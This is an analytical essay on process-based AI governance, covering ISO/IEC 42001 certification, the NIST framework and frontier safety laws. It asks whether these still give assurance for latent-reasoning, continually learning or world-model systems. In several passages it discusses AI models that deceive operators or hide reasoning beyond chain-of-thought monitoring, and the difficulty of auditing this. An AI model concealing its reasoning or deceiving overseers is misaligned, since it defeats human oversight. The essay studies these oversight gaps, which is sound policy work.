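# Process-based AI management standards and audits, and whether they still work when AI architectures change

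## Rules for developers and rules for models

A process-based standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out who in an organization answers for an AI system, how staff assess its risks, what records they keep and how often managers review the results. Two well-known examples are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some laws also require large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling severe risks. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures.

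These instruments mostly govern the company and contain little about how engineers should build a model. They also date from a period when the most capable AI systems have been large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Would the instruments still apply to systems built on other principles? And if a company followed them fully with such a system, would outsiders have good reason to trust the system, even without a suitable technical test?

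### Process, design and outcome

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at a firm's planning, acting or output stage. A rule about process intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to look for its own hazards and write its own procedures. The paper's example from food safety is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant must list what could go wrong at each stage of production and identify the points where staff can remove a hazard or hold it to an acceptable level. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it and plans what to do when a check fails. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but the plant chooses its own limits and equipment.

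A rule about technical design intervenes in the acting stage, and fixes what the firm must use or build. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, take an AI example from Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets a mandatory standard for the "statistical properties" of the data on which developers train certain systems. (Article 9 of the same Act is a rule about process: it requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the whole life of a high-risk system.)

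A rule about outcomes leaves planning and design to the firm and measures the result. For instance, a regulator can put a car through a standard braking test whether or not AI controls the brakes.

Regulators can write a design rule only if they know which designs are good, and they can enforce an outcome rule only if they can measure the outcome. Coglianese and Lazer recommended process rules for industries in which firms differ widely and results are hard to monitor, and Coglianese and Crum think AI fits that description.

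A process requirement is a rule about what an organization must do. A technical check is a test or analysis of the AI system itself, and its result depends on the system's properties. A single rule can involve both. For example, a law may require a company to test its models without specifying which test to use.

A rule that requires a process can also depend on a technical threshold to determine which models it covers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans, but only for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier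 AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe that o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have escaped the bill. They would prefer the law to cover companies based on their research spending. Caputo (2025) raises a similar worry that laws that presuppose ever larger pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, may work poorly if developers come to rely on something else.

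### What an architecture is

The architecture of an AI system is the basic design that determines how it represents information, learns and produces behaviour. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights on the connections between them. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers train the weights on a large amount of text, train them further by rewarding useful behaviour, and then usually freeze them and release the result as a numbered version.

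A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass through its network. On a hard problem, it therefore writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to a person using scratch paper. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. People can read them, but they are not a complete record of what happens inside the network.

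A bigger network of the same kind is not a new architecture, but the boundary between old and new architectures is otherwise vague. For example, o1 was still a language model, though its developers had changed a good deal about how it learned.

Researchers disagree about whether the most capable systems will keep this design. Those who expect a change tend to point to a weakness in the current one. Written reasoning is slow and wordy, and the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) calls the move to reasoning in internal vectors (lists of numbers) "a fundamental paradigm change", partly because a vector can hold several lines of thought at once. *Position* (2026) criticizes the practice of training an agent and then freezing it. A frozen agent gets worse as conditions change until people retrain it, so the paper proposes that deployed agents decide for themselves when and how to update.

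Others expect future systems to resemble current ones. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls the night in mid-2023 when two OpenAI researchers concluded from early results on training language models to reason that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He adds that "we already see the shape of these systems". Three years after those results, reasoning language models operate computers, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects, which is a strong record for a design that its critics expect to be replaced.

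*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The experts disagreed about whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant. Taylor and colleagues did conclude that readable reasoning is a contingent property of today's systems that developers could lose. A rule meant to last has to work whether or not models' reasoning stays readable.

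### Three test cases

Three designs under active research are good tests of how far a rule depends on architecture. One drops the ordinary language model's readable reasoning, another drops its fixed version, and the third drops its way of choosing what to do next.

Take first a model that reasons without readable text. Write *x* for the question, *r* for the chain of thought and *a* for the answer. An ordinary reasoning model goes from *x* to *r* to *a*, and every element of *r* is a token. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) sets out the alternative in the same notation. At each position in the sequence the network computes a hidden state, which is a vector. Normally the model turns this vector into a token and reads the token back in. A continuous-thought model skips the token and feeds the vector itself in as the next input, so that the sequence becomes

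*x* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → … → *z*_L → *a*

where each *z* is a vector with no inherent meaning in words. The usual name for this is latent reasoning, and the model returns to text only to give its answer, as *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) defines it. The gain is that the model no longer has to squeeze each step through a vocabulary. The loss is the trace that a person could have read.

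*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), a research example, evaluates a looped transformer on standard sets of programming problems. This type of network runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that hidden steps may make the reasoning harder to inspect or monitor, and recommends external evaluation and testing before deployment.

A commercial model may already have moved partly in this direction. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but made less of its "thinking" visible. Hashim explains that the technique is "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning roughly how far it can think in one step before writing something down, is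 "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra must still write out much of its reasoning, and it is at most a partial instance of the test case. The shift can also be gradual. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), leading models can increasingly rely less on a chain of thought, or do without one, without losing capability. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

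The next case is an agent that keeps learning after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adopts a definition of continual learning as a model's ability to acquire and use knowledge bit by bit throughout its life. This typically means that the model's weights keep changing. Current language models are largely static because a network that learns a new task tends to get worse at its old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

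*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies two channels through which a deployed agent can adapt. It can keep its experience in its context, which is the material it reads before it acts, or it can update its weights. The results suggest that the two work best together, because training on tasks with checkable answers can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept. The difference matters to rule-makers because only weight updates change the underlying model. With such updates, two copies of an agent released on the same day may differ a month later, and neither may be the model that the developer tested. A safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour because a malicious user fed it poisoned data, or because it unlearned part of its safety training.

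*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model file comes with a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a language model to update its own weights within bounds that leave the shipped file unchanged. It divides the claim that this can work into eight steps, of which it proves one, supports six with measurements and leaves one open. Even if all eight hold, the update would still change the model's behaviour, because its purpose is to teach the model something new.

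The last case is a planner built on a learned model of the world. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes the two main parts. An encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into a compact internal state *s*. A predictor *P* estimates which state will follow if the system takes action *a*. The designer supplies a goal state *g* and a cost *c* that measures how far any state is from the goal, and the planner searches for the actions *a*₀, …, *a*_{T−1} that make the predicted total cost as small as possible:

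minimize *c*(*s*₁, *g*) + *c*(*s*₂, *g*) + … + *c*(*s*_T, *g*), where *s*_{t+1} = *P*(*s*_t, *a*_t)

A language model uses no such formula when it acts, and any aims it has are implicit in its weights. The planner's objective is explicit, so an inspector could read it, but the states it ranks are vectors, which the inspector may not be able to interpret.

Of the three designs, this one differs most from a language model. Many planners of this type use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 on the hypothesis that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in raw observations. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA that can either produce actions directly or sample candidate actions, run each through its learned dynamics and compare the predicted results. These planners are still much less economically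 important than language models, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier JEPA planners as "promising yet still limited".

### The argument for carrying over

None of these systems existed in commercial form when standards bodies began to write rules for managing AI. It is natural to reply that this hardly matters, because the rules are about companies. Set out in full, the reply runs:

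1. These instruments govern what developers do.
2. What developers must do does not depend on architecture.
3. So the instruments carry over to systems with new architectures.
4. Complying with them gives assurance about the new systems.

Statement (3) is meant to follow from (1) and (2). Statement (4) does not follow from (3), although it is easy to assume that it does. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated safety property, such as not deceiving its operators. It concerns the system itself, whereas the first three statements concern rules and the companies subject to them.

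So (4) can fail when (3) holds. Suppose a company builds a model that reasons in vectors. It names a responsible manager, assesses the risks, records its decisions, reviews them every quarter and passes an audit. The rules apply to the new model, and the company obeys them. But its only method for detecting deception is to read the chain of thought, which this model does not write. The company's file is complete but contains no evidence on whether the model deceives anyone. With a working method for detecting deception in the vectors, the same procedures could have produced a good deal of evidence.

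## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask for

Statements (1) and (2) of that argument are claims about what the instruments require, so we can check much of them against the instruments' wording. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) in December 2023. It became a European standard without modification in March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. India had already adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Adoption by a standards body does not oblige any company to follow the standard. Companies follow it by choice, or because a customer or a law requires it.

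ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organization uses to set objectives and try to meet them. It applies to organizations of any size that develop, supply or use AI. ISO describes the approach as "risk-based, process-oriented".

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organization plans its work, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) share this structure. A company that follows one of them can therefore add AI to its existing procedures.

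Suppose a company sells pharmacies a language model that answers customers' questions about medicines. Clause 4 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the company to determine what the system is for, whether the company acts as developer, supplier or user, who else has a stake in the system, and where the boundaries of the management system lie. The company must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and name someone to report on how the management system performs.

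Clause 6 covers planning, which involves most of the difficult decisions. The company must first write risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard does not set these criteria. A supplier that tolerates one wrong answer in a hundred and a supplier that tolerates one in a million can both conform, if each has set its criteria properly and keeps to them.

The company then carries out a risk assessment. It identifies the risks that affect its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and society, and, "where applicable", estimates how likely each risk is. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when staff repeat the assessment.

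The company must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers the consequences for people outside the company. For the pharmacy model, this would include what happens to a customer who follows bad advice, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as someone asking how much of a drug is fatal. The company then uses the results in its risk assessment. The standard gives little detail on how to carry out an impact assessment, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is a separate guide to it.

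After the assessments, the company chooses how to treat each risk, and designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. Clause 7 covers support: money, competent staff, communication and document control.

Clause 8 is the "do" part of the cycle. The company carries out its plans and keeps records that show it did. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals, or when significant changes "are proposed or occur", and reviews the consequences of unintended changes. Clause 9 is the "check" part. The company decides what to measure and how, audits itself, and presents the results to top management. Clause 10 is the "act" part. If a pharmacist discovers that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, and this breaks a requirement the company has set, the company must correct the fault, look for its cause, check for similar faults, and later review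 whether the correction worked.

This is a sensible way to manage almost anything, but how much safety it produces depends mostly on the company's risk criteria and measurement methods, which the clauses don't specify.

### The controls, and the statement of which ones apply

A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. According to a note to the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

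Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine areas: policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most of them require the company to define, document or establish something. For example, the company must have a process for staff to report concerns and another for recording where its data came from.

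A company determines which controls it needs based on its own risks, then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it has not left out anything necessary. It does not have to adopt every control on the list, and it may add its own. A statement of applicability lists the necessary controls and gives the company's reasons for including some and excluding others. The company can, for example, exclude a control because its own risk assessment did not find it necessary. A company that only uses a model bought from a supplier might exclude several controls on design, and an auditor would read its reasons.

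Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control in Annex A, using "should" where Annex A uses "shall". Companies may modify the guidance or replace it with their own approach, and they need not justify doing so in the statement of applicability.

A few controls concern the AI system more directly. One requires the data used to develop and operate the system to meet the company's data quality requirements. Another requires that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Satisfying these controls may well take a technical check, but the company writes the requirements that the data or the system must meet.

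### How certification works

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without telling anyone. If it wants outside confirmation, it hires a certification body, a firm that audits management systems and issues certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for these firms. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually cited as ISO/IEC 42006, adds the rules for AI. It was published in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001.

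The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people work as the documents describe. At the pharmacy supplier, the auditors would confirm in stage 1 that a procedure for handling reported errors exists. In stage 2, they might pick five reported errors and read the files on each to check whether staff followed the procedure.

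A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Dhiman. These audits are shorter than the initial one and need not cover the whole management system. To renew the certificate, the company must go through a recertification audit. The certificate applies to the management system and not to a model, so a company may replace its model several times within one term and remain certified, as long as it follows its own change procedures.

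Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and COFRAC in France, check the certifiers and can assess them against ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the company, and the company examines the AI system, so only the company necessarily tests the model.

Many of the rules in 42006 protect the auditors' independence. A certifier may not sell its clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not recommend specific solutions, outsource the certification work, or carry out its clients' internal audits, even under another name.

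Auditors must also meet competence rules. Each needs a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. They also need experience auditing other management systems, either ten audit days or three complete audits. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the responsible part of the management system. One year of AI work may be enough to follow a company's records on data quality, but it is little preparation for judging a test of whether a model deceives its operators. A certifier can bring in technical experts for that.

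Auditors' access to a developer's confidential material is negotiable. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data, the standard's two examples. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. Otherwise, the audit proceeds. A certifier can therefore certify a developer under the standard even if its auditors have not seen the code or the data.

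### What a certificate attests

A company receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after an outside body has audited its AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it conformed to the standard. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The company may advertise its certified management system but may not use the certificate to justify a label on its model.

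Product certification is different and has its own standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier checks the product against requirements for that product. A scheme for pharmacy models, for example, could specify test questions and a maximum error rate. The certifier would test one named version, and if it passed, the supplier could mark that version as conforming. If the supplier then changed the model, the certifier would have to decide whether the old result still held.

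The introduction to 42006 allows a product certification scheme to take an existing 42001 certificate into account so that nobody has to repeat the same checks. But someone has to write the product requirements first, and that is the hard part for a property such as honesty.

Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read its scope and, if the company will share it, the statement of applicability. Under clause 4, the company sets the scope itself and may include only part of the organization. A certificate for the team that sells an assistant to businesses does not automatically cover the laboratory that trains the next model. Dhiman explains that the standard also does not define which risks are too high, but leaves that to context, contracts or, in the European Union, law.

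### The NIST framework

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on 26 January 2023, at the direction of a 2020 act of Congress. Its first part discusses what AI risk is and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. The second part, the Core, groups the work of managing risk into four functions.

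*Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and it applies across the whole organization at every stage. The other three functions apply to particular systems. *Map* means identifying the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there. *Measure* means analysing those risks, testing for them and tracking them. *Manage* means prioritizing the risks and acting on them. The pharmacy supplier would map how customers might misread an answer, measure how often the model gives a dangerous one, and manage the problem by, for example, sending questions about drug combinations to a human pharmacist.

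Each function divides into categories and subcategories, which describe states the organization should reach. One subcategory, Govern 1.6, is that "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". For this reason, Dhiman calls the framework "outcome-based rather than prescriptive". But most of these outcomes are conditions inside the organization, not measured results like those from a braking test, so in the terms used earlier they are process requirements.

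The framework and the ISO standard overlap a great deal. A NIST table matches the framework's subcategories to passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs the inventory of AI systems with the ISO guidance on documenting data, tools, computing and staff, and the safe retirement of old systems with the guidance on operation and monitoring. Dhiman warns that such tables can mislead by making the instruments look interchangeable, even though only one supports a certificate.

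NIST's framework is voluntary, and companies cannot be certified against it. A company can say that it follows the framework and hire a consultant to support the claim, but there is no audit cycle or accredited certifier to verify it. Lawmakers can still attach legal benefits to following the framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered companies a legal defence if they followed either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

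The NIST framework is also under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Organizations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, must determine whether climate change is relevant to them. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main web page on the subject, stated in mid-2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised". By the end of September the agency had renamed its general page on AI, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed the framework under its old name. NIST appears not to have released a revised text by early December 2026. The changes the White House specified concern social and political subjects, not the design of AI systems, but NIST has also promised to update the framework as the technology develops. It has already issued supplements, including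 a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

### A requirement on testing, worked through

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 shows how much such a requirement leaves open. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a single sentence requires the organization to document how it will verify and validate the AI system and the criteria for using those methods. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it suits its intended use.

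Suppose the pharmacy supplier worries that its model will recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. An auditor could accept evidence like this:

- a test plan that names the risk, describes the method and sets a limit for release, such as harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of questions
- a description of the test questions, with reasons for thinking that they resemble what customers ask
- dated results for the version that the company intended to release
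- the signature of the manager who approved the release, and a record of what the company did when an earlier version failed

Say the company asked 300 questions and pharmacists found no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent questions would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore claim, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that the true rate lies below 1 per cent. With only 50 questions the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, and a clean result would mean very little. An auditor with some statistics can check this, and can ask to see the answers.

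The calculation holds only if the test questions come from the same population as the real ones. If pharmacists wrote tidy questions and customers type misspelled fragments, the rate of harmful answers in use may be much higher. Even a rate just under 1 per cent means nearly 100 harmful answers a day if customers ask 10,000 questions, which a reasonable person might call intolerable. The standard sets no limit that an auditor could use to overrule the company, although a law on medicines might.

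Read alone, the control requires the company only to define measures, document them and set criteria. Annex B adds that staff should then evaluate the system against those criteria, but only as guidance. However, clause 8 requires the company to implement the controls it has chosen and monitor whether they are effective, and clause 9 requires methods of measurement that "ensure valid results". A strict auditor who found the supplier testing its model on questions about opening hours could therefore report a failure to conform. A lenient auditor might accept the same file because it contains a plan, a criterion and a signature.

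The guidance also covers what to do when a model fails its own test. The company should then reconsider the system's intended use, its required performance, and how to deal with the effects on people. For example, the company could restrict the model to simpler questions, or relax the limit if managers accept the extra risk and record that decision.

So the company first decides that its test is adequate. Its managers accept the remaining risk, and the certifier's auditor judges whether the evidence meets the requirement. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) offers technical guidance that could inform all of them. It covers approaches such as simulation and formal methods (using mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves). Control A.6.2.4 does not require a company to use any of these approaches.

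NIST divides the decision in much the same way. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced in August, notes that the agency's risk management framework calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The draft offers a four-stage method for assembling an assessment. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organizations would build evaluations from their own objectives, "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". This allows for the fact that a test for a pharmacy model is no use for a model that steers a crane, but it also lets an organization with undemanding objectives build an easy test.

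Dangerous drug combinations are an easy case because a pharmacist can tell whether an answer is wrong. It is harder to audit whether a model hides what it knows from its operators. The company might document a procedure for reading the model's chain of thought, set a threshold for suspicious passages and keep careful records, and the file would look much like the one on drug combinations. But to judge whether the procedure detects concealment, the auditor would need to know how faithfully the chain of thought reflects what the network computes, and there are no known correct answers to check that against.

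### Passages that assume machine learning, training data or a release

Some parts of both texts would apply to any AI system, while others describe the systems their drafters knew. The table sorts the main passages by their assumptions about AI systems and by how binding they are.

| Passage | What it presupposes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4 to 10 | An AI system that an organization develops, supplies or uses; no mention of machine learning or training data | Requirement |
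| Annex A, controls on data (A.7) | Developers build and run the system with data | Control that a company may exclude with reasons |
| Annex A, control on deployment (A.6.2.5) | A moment of deployment, before which staff can check the system | Control that a company may exclude with reasons |
| Annex B on data, tools and design (B.4.3, B.4.4, B.6.2.3) | Mostly machine learning, with training, validation and test data and a choice of learning algorithm | Guidance |
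| Annex B on operation (B.6.2.6) | Design goals against which staff can monitor the system; retraining when its performance drifts | Guidance |
| Annex B on data quality (B.7.4) | In part, supervised or semi-supervised learning, in which people label some or all of the examples | Guidance |
| NIST framework, summary | Systems that "may be trained on data that can change over time"; a life cycle with stages | Voluntary |

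The pattern supports statement (2). The clauses that every certified company must meet contain almost no assumptions about design. The assumptions become more specific as the text becomes less binding. Annex C of the ISO standard, which is for information only, has a heading for risk sources related to machine learning, as the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows. NIST's definition of an AI system is also broad. It covers any machine-based system that can, for a given set of objectives, produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes both language models and planners built on a learned model of the world.

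All three test cases learn from data, so the passages on machine learning mostly apply to them too. A model that reasons in vectors still has training data with a provenance, and its developer still chose a learning algorithm.

Some of the guidance already fits language models poorly. The passage on operation, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, names the tasks that should determine how a company measures performance: "classification, regression, ranking, clustering or dimensionality reduction". Writing text is not among these examples. The passage then illustrates a suitable measure with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of true positives that it finds):

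F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This guidance works for a system that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. A chatbot's free-form reply can't be counted as a positive or a negative until someone devises a way to grade it, which is the hard part. ISO and IEC published the guidance a year after ChatGPT appeared. A company can depart from it without giving a reason in its statement of applicability and still conform to the standard, but the guidance gives little help to an auditor of a language model.

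The assumption of a release matters more because it affects the controls. Approval before deployment makes most sense if the system stays the same afterwards. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 notes that continuously learning systems "change their behaviour during use" and need special consideration, and Annex B advises companies to monitor such systems so that they continue to meet their design goals. The advice includes no method for doing this and no rule for when many small updates amount to the "significant change" that triggers a new risk assessment under clause 8, so the company has to make that judgement too.

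## Safety frameworks that developers must publish and follow

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover every kind of AI, from a pharmacy's chatbot to the most capable models. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have added rules for the few companies that develop the most capable models. These rules centre on a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will identify, test for and reduce severe risks from those models. The developer must write this document and follow it.

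### From promise to duty

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, international and industry rules, traces part of this history. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish a framework. The agreement set no fines for companies that broke it, though they risked embarrassment.

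California's first attempt to go further was SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. One of its most controversial provisions required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After the veto, the governor convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The legislature then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

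California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with the legislature's reasons for making frameworks compulsory. The legislature reasoned that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. So it required all large developers to do what the more careful companies already did. Everyone therefore knew the duty was feasible, but it also meant that the companies had largely designed the rule that would bind them. CSIS found that in other states, too, the stricter bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

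New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the Act much closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, so that a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

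Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which copies most of SB 53 but adds a yearly independent audit. No other state had required one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from developers and civil society. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, following the code is optional, but a company that declines to sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The safety and security chapter, one of three, is relevant only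 to what the Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

Which companies and models each of these instruments covers depends on legal definitions and on thresholds for the computation used in training.

### What the state laws require

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, review before release, protection of model weights from theft, and the response to serious incidents. Another is the risk from models used only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

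A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition describes what a model does and the harm that results, so it would apply equally well to a chatbot, a planner or a model that reasons in vectors.

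When a developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. The report includes basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

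The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects. It requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's text requires only that the company "describes" how it "approaches" them. New York's attorney general might be able to use the stricter wording against a company that covered a subject in one vague paragraph. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules, so the state can require more information without passing another act.

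| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Public | Public and detailed | Public | Full text to regulator; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; risk summaries machine-readable | Full text to regulator |
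| Outsiders | Developer discloses any role they had | Developer discloses any role they had | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

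Soon after the governor signed California's SB 53, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that it would take effect in January 2026. In early December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force.

A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, hiding a serious incident, making a materially false statement about its framework, or failing to follow the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The sums are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $1 billion takes in $1 million in about nine hours. The bad publicity from a lawsuit may well worry a developer more than the money. The European penalties are too large for a large developer to treat as a minor expense.

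The state laws may not last in their present form. According to CSIS, a federal executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, the federal government announced a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

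### Audits and outside evaluators

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, and legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but left it out of the final text. Both laws require a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but a developer could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses them.

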